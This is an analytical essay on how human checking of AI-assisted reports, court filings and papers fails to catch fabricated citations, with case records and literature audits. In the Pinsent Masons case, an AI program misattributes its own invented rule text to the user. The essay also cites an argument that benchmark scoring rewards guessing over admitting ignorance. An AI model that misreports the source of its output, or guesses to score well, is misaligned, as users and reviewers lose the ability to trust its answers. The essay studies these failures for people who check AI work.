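# Human checking of AI-assisted professional work, and where it fails

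## What human checking of AI output has to do

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now draft research summaries, consulting reports, court filings and news copy. Some of their output is hallucination, which is false content presented as fact. Organisations that use these models rely largely on people to find the false content before the work goes out. A verification loop is the sequence of human checks that AI-assisted work passes through before release, with errors sent back for correction.

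Much of the research on such loops concerns citations because researchers can count them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that a cited work either exists or does not, whereas most other claims take judgement to settle. They also suspect that science, with its indexes and editorial checks, is close to the best case and that other fields do worse. That is plausible, but they measured only science.

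### How a model arrives at a citation to nothing

A language model learns from a very large body of text which sequences of words are likely. The layout of a reference (surnames, year, title, journal, pages) recurs constantly in that text, so a model reproduces it almost without error. But no rule connects a particular team of authors to a particular volume number, so if that fact appeared once or never in the training text, the model has no pattern from which to work it out. It still produces a plausible reference in perfect format.

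Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, after the first stage of training, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of arbitrary facts of this sort that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, we should expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better.

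Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined one invented citation in detail. He asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, without access to search, for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, with a 2010 date, a journal, a volume and page numbers. No such paper exists. Some of the surnames, the opening words of the title and the journal name come from different real publications, and the rest is made up. Niimi also checked 100 computer science references from the same model and found that 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing. References to much-cited papers were the most accurate.

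Most people now use chatbots that can search the web, and this changes the mix of errors. Without search, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, could not match between 11.4% and 56.8% of references to a real work, depending on which of ten models produced them. With search, the invented reference becomes rare. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, collected 720 answers to medical questions from three chatbots in July 2026 and found 23 citations that led to no real publication, against 7,676 that did. Wrong details are more stubborn. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-equipped models the title and author of a real paper and asked for the full reference; only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than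 for famous ones. A search tool does not cure this because, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) explains, the model can still corrupt the details while it processes the search results. (These studies set different tasks, so their percentages do not subtract from one another.)

### Verification, review and sign-off

People use "checking" for at least three activities. Verification is comparing a statement with its source or with other independent evidence. Review is reading a draft to judge its quality, which may or may not include verification. In sign-off, a named person accepts responsibility for releasing the work.

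A document can be reviewed and signed off without being verified. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and its web address as "to be updated". Anyone who tried to look it up would have known within seconds that it was fake. Yet three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper, and its authors had submitted it under their own names. The reviewers may well have assessed the method and results carefully, since they could do that without opening the bibliography.

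Some courts now require lawyers who sign a filing to vouch for its citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions an amendment to court rules under which filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can still sign such a statement without having checked the citations.

When a model corrects a draft, the result is new output, and someone has to check that too. According to a news report, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result, which nobody had checked. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

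### Kinds of error, from easier to harder

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) sorts false citations into three levels by what it takes to detect them: the work does not exist, its details are wrong, or it does not support the claim. Professional documents need a longer list. Niimi's marketing citation, with some alterations, can illustrate the first four entries.

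The citation GPT-4.1 produced is a fabricated reference, meaning that the cited work does not exist. A checker with no knowledge of marketing can search for the title in a catalogue such as Google Scholar, find nothing, and then look at what the journal printed on the cited pages.

Now suppose that the model had found the genuine paper whose title begins "RFM and CLV", but had kept Chitturi and Raghunathan as its authors. The result is a real reference with wrong details. A title search succeeds, so a checker who stops there will pass it. The checker has to open the record and compare every field: authors, year, journal, volume, pages. Ansari put 27 of his 100 references mainly in this class. He rated another four as harder still, because each carried a valid identifier that led to a real paper, only with a different title and different authors. A checker who clicks the link and sees a paper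 may take that as confirmation. (Ansari did all the coding himself, so the exact proportions deserve some caution.)

A report can cite a paper correctly and still quote a sentence that the paper does not contain. Checking the citation against a catalogue will not expose the invented quotation. The checker has to search for the quoted words in the full text, which may be behind a paywall.

The report might instead say, without quoting, that according to the paper, firms which ranked their customers this way raised their profits. If the paper did not measure this, the claim is unsupported, meaning that the cited source exists but does not contain what the writer attributes to it. Searching the text for "profit" could easily find the word anyway, so the checker must read the passage and enough around it to know what the paper tested. Ali and Elawady consider this too laborious to do for every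 citation and would check a sample, starting with those that support the central claims. Such errors are common in scholarly citing generally, and *SemanticCite* (2025) reports that they average 25% in prestigious science journals.

A single filing can contain several of these errors. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which counsel had used ChatGPT. A catalogue search can identify the fabricated authorities but not the misrepresented cases.

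Even a perfect comparison with the sources does not catch a wrong inference. Suppose the marketing report accurately cites a finding that recent customers are the most likely to buy again, and concludes that the firm should spend its advertising budget on them. That conclusion does not follow, because those customers might have bought again without the advertising. The conclusion appears in none of the sources, so the checker has to redo the reasoning, which requires understanding the subject about as well as a competent author would.

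Omissions are harder to check because they leave no sentence to verify. Liu and colleagues compared the chatbots' medical answers with 20 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviewers search systematically for every eligible study. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included, and the figure ranged from 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63.1% for GPT-5.5. Larger trials were more likely to be cited. The prompts asked for individual studies but not for a complete list, so the omissions were not strictly failures. Still, a checker who verified only the cited studies would miss the rest. To find them, the checker must already know the literature or search it themselves.

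Citing repealed law, which Charlotin records as a separate type of error, is similar. The statute is real, the wording may be exact, and it may once have supported the point. The document does not mention the repeal, so a checker who never looks for later changes will not find it.

### Who checks, and in what order

Usually the author, meaning whoever prompted the model and put the draft together, checks it first, a colleague or manager reads it next, and an editor or quality reviewer goes through it before release. The client, the opposing lawyer or an ordinary reader may find an error that all of them missed, but by then the work has been released.

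The British government's guidance on producing sound analysis, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), sets out a version of this. In a draft chapter, *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, the analyst carries out checks, a second person, the assurer, reviews those checks and adds more, and the commissioner who requested the analysis accepts it as fit for purpose. The assurer's additional checks are much more valuable than the review, because the analyst's record can reveal that a check is missing but not that the analyst checked a reference and wrongly passed it.

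A check is independent if an earlier check's misses don't make its own misses more likely. A manager who skims the references because the author has "already done them" is not checking independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, can weaken every stage of checking at once.

Academic publishing shows how little extra stages may add when nobody's job is to verify. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The moderators do not set out to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 papers with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, to their later journal versions. After authors, reviewers and editors had worked on the papers, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

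### Catch rate, escape rate and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of errors that a check finds. The escape rate is the share of finished documents that still contain an error after all checks. A false alarm is a correct passage that a checker marks as wrong.

Suppose an office produces 20 reports in a month, and ten of them contain two errors each. The checker finds 16 of the 20 errors, a catch rate of 80%. If the four remaining errors are in four different reports, 4 of the 20 reports go out with errors, and the escape rate is 20%. If they are in two reports, the escape rate is 10%, though the catch rate is the same. If the checker also marks 30 correct passages, 30 of the 46 marks are false alarms, and the writers spend most of their correcting time on passages that were already right.

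The first two measures differ widely for long documents. If a report contains *n* errors and the checker finds each with probability *c*, independently of the others, then at least one error gets through with probability 1 − *c*ⁿ. For a checker who finds nine errors in ten (*c* = 0.9), that probability is about 34% if the report contains four errors and about 65% if it contains ten.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers therefore use a planted-error test, inserting known errors into a document and counting how many a checker finds. Ali and Elawady ran a small pilot of this kind with software as the checker. In a set of 100 student citations, they planted ten non-existent references and ten with corrupted details. Claude flagged all ten non-existent references, and Gemini flagged nine, missing one whose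 title closely resembled that of a real paper. Claude's result is not conclusive, because a checker with a true catch rate of 75% would find all ten about one time in eighteen. Ali and Elawady also don't report how many of the 80 unaltered citations were wrongly flagged.

A failed search for a reference does not prove that it was fabricated. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that his matching software had flagged as hallucinated, and it classed eight as real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, found that many suspicious references were correct or contained ordinary human errors. Often the error came from the publisher's database, which in one case had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

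An error that reaches the reader shows little about how checking failed. When Deloitte Australia had to refund money over fabricated citations in a government report, either nobody had compared the citations with a catalogue or somebody had and missed the fabricated ones, and the two failures need different remedies. The evidence therefore has to show whether the check was done, whether it found the errors, and what made the difference. Surveys and work logs help show whether people checked. Measuring whether they found the errors requires material with a known number of errors. Finding out what made the difference is hardest, because it requires comparing checkers who differ in one respect, such as how much time they had or what they stood to lose by admitting doubt.

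## Case records from consulting, law, journalism and government

When an error in AI-assisted work becomes public, the people responsible often have to explain in writing how it was missed. Some of these explanations, mainly letters to clients and evidence given to judges, are detailed enough that a reader can trace a false sentence from one person who could have caught it to the next.

The failures fall into three groups. In some, nobody compared the text with its source. In others, somebody checked and missed the error. In the rest, somebody checked carefully but could not have found the error, because the check tested something else. One document may go through several checks that fail in different ways, so it makes more sense to sort the checks than the cases.

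### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 the Australian employment department hired Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which welfare recipients can lose payments if they don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. The Department of Finance (2025) and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released their correspondence about it under freedom of information law.

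Deloitte used generative AI for three tasks. The department had assessed in advance and agreed to one of them, the analysis of computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's own systems. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house Deloitte tool that runs on OpenAI models, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to "complete and format citations". Staff entered the full source list and the draft citations and asked for finished citations in the required style.

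Deloitte called completing and formatting citations publishing tasks, but completing a citation differs from formatting it because the model has to supply any missing details. That would explain the errors well, though Deloitte doesn't say how they arose.

Everyone on the team was required to review AI output against the source materials and had been trained to do so. Deloitte says staff reviewed the output before using it and corrected some errors but missed others. It does not say how many errors they caught or missed, or whether they looked up each reference or only read through the list.

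An outsider found the errors. On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist passed a welfare academic's concerns to the department, which asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. The concerns centred on four references. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. One of the two nonexistent books appeared in references on five pages. The third reference, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, did not appear to exist either. The fourth gave the right author, journal and issue for a real article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte had also cited Carney's article to support a point about modular system design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

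A catalogue search would have exposed the two books, though not the misuse of Carney's article.

Deloitte then checked the whole report again, under the direction of its Chief Risk Officer. It found further errors that the first check had missed, including some in the shortened court summary, and maintained that none of them affected the report's findings. The reviewers now knew there were errors to find, and they may also have been different people with more time, so we can't say which of these made the difference.

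Deloitte and its client, the employment department, disagree about what the firm told the department. Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that it had advised the employment department of the cause of the errors. The employment department's deputy secretary objected on 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and references, but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax, partly because the firm had acknowledged that it did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI use. When Deloitte sent the corrected report on 26 September, it explained that it had added a note about the AI tool for code analysis, but its covering letter did not mention AI in connection with the citations.

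### Checks that nobody made

The best-documented example is *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a case in a London insolvency court. The evidence included 59 pages of a lawyer's exchanges with an AI program, along with the emails and messages between the lawyers. The law firm Pinsent Masons had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a successor. Judges usually deal with such applications on paper, and nobody opposes them. The judge, Mullen, could find no express power to release a liquidator from liability, so he asked the firm what power he had to do so.

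A junior associate put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. It first cited rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which deals with court files. The associate asked, "what about 12.37?", the rule named on the application form. The program then said the power was in rule 12.37(5). When the associate asked for the exact words, it produced a passage in convincing legal style with two lettered sub-paragraphs, the first of which covered the release of the outgoing office-holder. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may make an application. The output also included advice to compare the wording with legislation.gov.uk, the government's database of statutes, before relying on it.

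Pinsent Masons had a policy for this situation. Users had to fact-check all AI output, and a suitably qualified person had to check any client work produced with it. Three lawyers could have done so:

- The junior associate does not appear to have opened the rule. The email in which the associate reported the result quoted the invented text and did not mention AI.
- The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself without success. She had, however, known courts to grant release, so she thought her colleague had found something that she had missed. She did not look up the rule.
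- The partner received the draft letter a little after noon on 30 March 2026 and replied at 1.10pm that it looked "good to go". He took the quotation at face value.

The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because, as she later told the court, the partner had checked it. So the partner relied on the associates, and one of the associates relied on the partner. Neither supervisor knew that the text had come from an AI program, and Mullen accepted that they might have expected a qualified solicitor to quote a statute only from an authoritative source. He still thought that they should have looked. (He made no final findings of fact, and he had no statement from the junior associate.)

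Mullen found the error himself. He had read that chapter of the rules often enough that the quotation surprised him, so he checked the rule on legislation.gov.uk and in a textbook, then searched the full rules for the phrases. There was no opposing party to challenge the text, so a judge who didn't know the area might well have accepted it.

A similar failure at the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, lasted longer. On 3 June 2025, while acting for the Romanian authorities in two extradition appeals, it produced a document that relied on two nonexistent decisions, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), the judgment by the judge who heard the appeals, sets out the prosecutors' explanation. They thought the citations probably came from generative AI, but said the critical failing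 was that a reviewing lawyer "did not properly check" the document before filing. That wording doesn't quite rule out a careless check, but even a careless search for either title should have found no such case.

A junior barrister's submissions of 12 June then repeated the two citations. Nobody noticed the error for eight months, including in September, when a judge decided on the papers to give permission to appeal. In early February 2026, a week before the hearing, the lawyers on the other side searched the usual databases for the two cases and could not find them. Junior counsel for the Romanian authorities had independently failed to find them shortly before. It seems that everyone who merely handled the documents passed the error on, and that it came to light once people wanted to read the decisions.

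Extra signatures don't help much if each signatory assumes that somebody else has checked the work. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers in one case had violated this rule by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. It based the sanctions on each lawyer's role and released one of the five from any further penalty.

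In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case, a lawyer filed Claude's corrections to a brief without reading them, even though his law clerk's earlier check had shown him that the draft was unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge, who found it "difficult to fathom" how the lawyer could have trusted Claude to repair the brief. The judge imposed a $1,000 sanction. A general warning that models hallucinate would probably have added little to what the lawyer already knew from his clerk.

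Newsrooms have had similar failures. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 titles, ten of which were invented but attributed to real authors. The freelance writer had used AI and admitted that he had not checked the result. The newspaper's staff had not reviewed the supplement because the paper assumed that the syndicator, King Features, edited its material. Readers noticed the fake titles. In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article containing invented quotations attributed to a software developer, who had spotted them himself. The reporter said that he had used AI tools to extract passages from the developer's blog and had not compared them with the blog before publication.

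### Checks that missed the error

The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had two layers of protection, which failed in different ways. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed that some of the citations were wrong. A Sullivan & Cromwell partner learned of this a week after the filing and wrote to the judge on 18 April. In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), he acknowledged that the errors included AI hallucinations and took responsibility for them.

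Lawyers at the firm could use generative AI only after completing two training modules with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also required them to check every AI-produced citation independently. The partner says that the lawyers preparing the motion did not follow the AI policy, so nobody made that check. The firm also had a general process for reviewing the citations in its filings, whether or not AI had produced them, and he says that it did not catch the errors. He does not explain what the lawyers had used AI for, who reviewed the citations or how.

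The letter lists every correction, which is more than most organisations publish. The list covers 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections keep the case name but change the page, volume, year or quoted words. One replaces a quotation about conduct that had "obscured the disposition of estate assets" with different words from a different page of the same decision. Confirming only that each case existed would not have caught such errors, which may explain why the review missed them. The urgency of the motion may also explain it, but the partner gives neither explanation.

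The firm then reviewed its other filings in the matter again and listed corrections to another 21 paragraphs in five documents. It called the errors mostly clerical and did not believe that AI had caused any of them. If that is right, and the documents had gone through the ordinary citation review, as one would expect, then the review was also missing many human errors, and its weakness wasn't specific to AI. But the firm's attribution is hard to test from outside. Two of the corrections replace the titles of reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. A model might attribute a plausible but wrong title to a real organisation, but people who cite from memory also do this.

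In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, someone also checked the work but missed the errors, at least according to counsel's first account. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the plaintiffs' lead counsel filed a brief on 22 January 2026 that contained fabricated quotations, inaccurate citations and invented legal propositions. The defendants pointed out the errors five days later. The next day, counsel acknowledged that he had used a generative AI tool and said the errors had been missed because of an oversight in a paralegal's check of the citations.

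*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, adds that the lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or reviewing their work. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of Perplexity Enterprise.

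But counsel also acknowledged that the AI output was "not verified" before filing, according to *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), a Delaware lawyer's summary of the court's July ruling. A cite-check could still have taken place, because a paralegal can check that each citation has the correct form and leads to a real case without checking what the case says. None of the accounts describes the check closely enough to tell whether this happened. If it did, the paralegal may have done the assigned job correctly, and the oversight was that the assignment didn't include checking what the cases say.

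Deloitte's review also belongs in this group. But in all three cases, the evidence that a check took place is the organisation's own statement. Admitting that a check missed errors is more comfortable than admitting that nobody checked, so some of these reviews may have been less thorough than they sound.

### Checks aimed at the wrong thing

The correction in *Leiske* is an example of fixing what a checker can see. Counsel's revised brief removed the quotation marks from nonexistent quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the defendants objected again, he insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and accused the defendants of exploiting the errors.

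Removing the quotation marks was not enough. Suppose a brief states that in *Smith v. Jones* the court held that "a director may always recover legal costs in advance". This claims both that the decision contains those words and that the court held what they express. If the court never considered advance payment, both claims are false. Removing the quotation marks withdraws only the first. The second, on which the argument depends, is still unsupported, and it is now harder to catch because a checker can no longer search for the exact words.

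In her July letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) explains that she took over the case only to resolve objections to a magistrate's report. She ended up dealing with the AI errors until November. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, reports that she ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 for his lack of care but did not penalise the firm. The lawyer's clients won the underlying dispute, so he may not have needed the false propositions.

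At Pinsent Masons, the junior associate tried to confirm the invented rule, but relied on the AI program that had invented it. At 2.27pm on 30 March, after both supervisors had approved the letter, the associate again asked the program what rule 12.37(5) said. The program repeated the invented text, with another warning to check it. The associate told it to search for the wording, and the search failed. When the associate asked where the quotation had come from, the program replied that it had come from the associate's own message. The associate had pasted the text into the conversation, but the program had invented it earlier.

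This exchange took about 15 minutes. According to its last message, checking the official text would take only a few minutes. The associate removed the quotation marks, left the words "provides as follows" in front of the passage, and sent the letter at 2.51pm.

Asking a model to repeat its answer does not verify it, because both answers come from the same source. If they agree, the model may only be repeating the same error. Two weeks later, after the judge had queried the quotation, the associate pasted the full text of the real rule 12.37 into the same program. This time it correctly reported that the quoted wording appeared nowhere in the rule. It could have made this comparison from the start if it had been given the rule's text.

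The firm again checked the wrong thing when it replied to the judge, who had asked where the words came from. The associate, drafting with the AI program again, wrote that the passage had been a summary of several provisions and not a quotation. The senior associate checked that the reply described those provisions accurately, but reading the insolvency rules could not tell her how the earlier letter came to be written. She needed to ask her colleague where the text had come from and keep asking until she had a clear answer. In the court's view the explanation was not credible, and it misled the court a second time.

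The Australian department's scrutiny of Deloitte's AI use had a similar problem. Before the work began, the department reviewed a proposal covering the tools, the risks and how Deloitte would limit them, and consented to the use of AI on computer code. The problems came from the summary and the citations, which that consent did not cover. Code analysis may well have looked like the riskier use, because it was central to the review. But Deloitte had not told the department about the other uses, so the department had no reason to check for them.

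### Limits of the case records

These records contain only failures, because when a checker finds a fabricated reference before release, the author deletes it and nobody reports it to a judge. We know about the successful check in *Brooks* only because the correction that followed failed.

The effect on our impression of checking could be large. Suppose that 100 draft reports each contain one fabricated reference. Reviewers catch 90 of them, ten reports go out with the error, and outsiders notice three. The public record would consist of three failed reviews and no successful ones, although the catch rate was 90%. It would look the same if reviewers had caught none and outsiders had noticed three of the 100. So we can't use case records to estimate how often checking works.

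The case records also don't show how many AI-assisted documents the same people released, so we can't turn the number of incidents into a rate. The prosecutors in the extradition case came closest to providing that number. Senior managers went through 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled and found no similar problem. That is somewhat reassuring about this lawyer, but even if the managers missed nothing and the 78 cases were typical of the lawyer's work, the true rate of such errors could still be nearly 4%. At that rate, a run of 78 clean cases would occur about one time in twenty. We also can't apply the result to other lawyers, because the review covered only one.

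The mix of professions is misleading too. In litigation, opponents have a motive to look up each authority, and judges can demand an explanation. Most consulting reports face neither check. Deloitte's errors came out because a specialist happened to read the report and recognised that something was wrong with the references. Many similar reports may never have had such a reader, so the small number of known consulting cases is weak evidence that consultants make fewer errors. The cases also overrepresent errors that an outsider can prove quickly, since it is easier to show a journalist that a cited book does not exist than that an inference is bad or a study is missing.

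Then there is the question of whom to believe. Almost every account comes from someone who stood to lose a client, a fee or a licence, and several first accounts turned out to be wrong. The prosecutors told the court in March 2026 that counsel for the Romanian authorities had not noticed the false citations until the other side raised them. In June, after the judge had circulated his draft judgment, they corrected this: junior counsel had already noticed. The chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs in January 2026 that his force did not use AI, and then had to write to them that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a football match that never took place, which the force had cited in support of a ban on visiting Israeli fans. (Some of this may be concealment, and some of it honest confusion about who did what.)

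I would not treat these records as equally reliable, then, but no single ranking fits all of them either.

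## Audits of published work

Researchers can come much closer to an error rate for scientific papers than the case records allow. They look up the references in a whole archive and count the fabricated ones that got past the authors, reviewers and editors. This gives roughly the rate at which one kind of error escapes human checking.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

The best-known audit appeared as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, and his colleagues used software to examine 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an American archive of biomedical papers. The papers contain about 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that links a reference to a record in the PubMed catalogue.

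At this scale even very accurate software raises a lot of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one reference in a thousand, it would produce about 97,000 of them, roughly 24 times the number of fabrications that the team eventually reported. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview, that this was the hardest technical problem. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the team dealt with it:

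1. The software fetched the catalogue record for each identifier and scored how closely it resembled the details printed in the paper.
2. References that matched badly went through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
3. The software looked for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the work turned up under a different identifier, the team counted a reference error. If it turned up nowhere, they counted a fabrication.

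Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team used AI to recognise informal abbreviations, so the filters should accept a reference that cites a stroke trial under a shortened title. If the identifier leads to a paper about asthma but the stroke trial exists, the reference is wrong but not fabricated. It counts as fabricated only if no catalogue lists the trial.

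The team flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. They validated the system on 500 records and put its precision at 91%, so about 9 in every 100 flagged references were probably not fabricated. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods. Her complaint is fair, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise over time. If the 360 or so false alarms were spread evenly across all the papers checked, they would make up about 1.5 of the 4 flagged references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and about 1.5 of the 57 in early 2026, so removing them would make the proportional rise larger.

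### Counting papers and counting references

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one paper in 458. For papers published in 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate.

Reports of the audit also give a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. A chart caption in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) shows that this rate counts fake citations, not the papers containing them. The affected papers were one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, and those 36 contained about 57 fabricated references.

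The rate per reference is far lower than the rate per paper. Over the whole period, about one checked reference in 24,000 was fabricated, but one paper in 880 contained at least one, because papers had an average of 39 checked references. The rate per paper is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust a bibliography, while the rate per reference gives a better idea of the work involved in checking. Even at the early 2026 rate, an editor who looked up every reference would check roughly 7,000 for each fabrication.

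Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on a urological operation had 18 among the 30 that the team could check. The team also found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. The team suspects a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to people who need publications.

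In October 2026, the same team published a similar audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that one paper in 1,600 was affected in 2023 and one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts checked 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. The fabrications were more concentrated than in the earlier audit, with 27 papers accounting for over a third of them.

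Both audits probably miss many fabrications. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* team excluded references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate what share of the fabrications their system found. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another work's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspected that publishers' or archives' software had attached many of these identifiers by mistake. If so, the count depends partly on how often such software attaches the wrong identifier, and a change in the software could alter the trend.

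### An estimate from the rise in unmatched references

In their May 2026 preprint, Zhao and colleagues avoid having to decide which references are fabricated. They collected 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a server for working papers in social science and law) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had titles that the software had extracted badly. After a language model removed the non-academic items and repaired the titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced this further.

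Some of the remaining references are real works that the catalogues lack. The share of references with no match was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and then rose, so Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess. For example, if 1% of references had no match before chatbots became common and 1.4% have none now, they attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to hallucination but do not identify which references were hallucinated.

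By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four archives for 2025, assuming the trends lasted until December.

The estimate assumes that ordinary error stayed at its old level. If authors had started to cite more works that the catalogues hadn't yet indexed, the excess would have grown without any hallucination. The estimate may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, and several papers can cite the same invented title. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that other papers cite but that lead to no publication.

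Checking references by hand can also fail, because a Google Scholar entry may exist only because someone else cited the same fabricated reference. Ansari found that one of the false NeurIPS citations had already appeared in the first version of a 2024 preprint, whose later versions corrected it. He thinks a model learned the citation from the preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it.

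Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. Their rate per reference is about 20 times the *Lancet* team's for late 2025. I suspect the requirement for an identifier explains most of the gap, though some of Zhao and colleagues' excess may be ordinary error.

In April 2026, *Nature* estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid references generated by AI, according to Retraction Watch. Zhao and colleagues' 147,000 citations, at one or two per paper, would be spread over roughly 100,000 papers. The *Nature* estimate is much closer to that figure than the *Lancet* count is, so the *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum.

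### How much moderation and journal review remove

Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Most hallucinated references still get past moderation, because moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject. If moderators rejected 6 of every 100 manuscripts, and each of those had 4.5 times as many hallucinated references as an accepted one, the rejected manuscripts would contain only about 22% of all hallucinated references. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' estimate, noted earlier, that 78.8% get through.

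The 21.2% that moderation stops does not measure how often moderators spot hallucinated citations. Moderators reject whole manuscripts, perhaps often without noticing the references, and Zhao and colleagues think hallucinated citations tend to occur alongside other faults.

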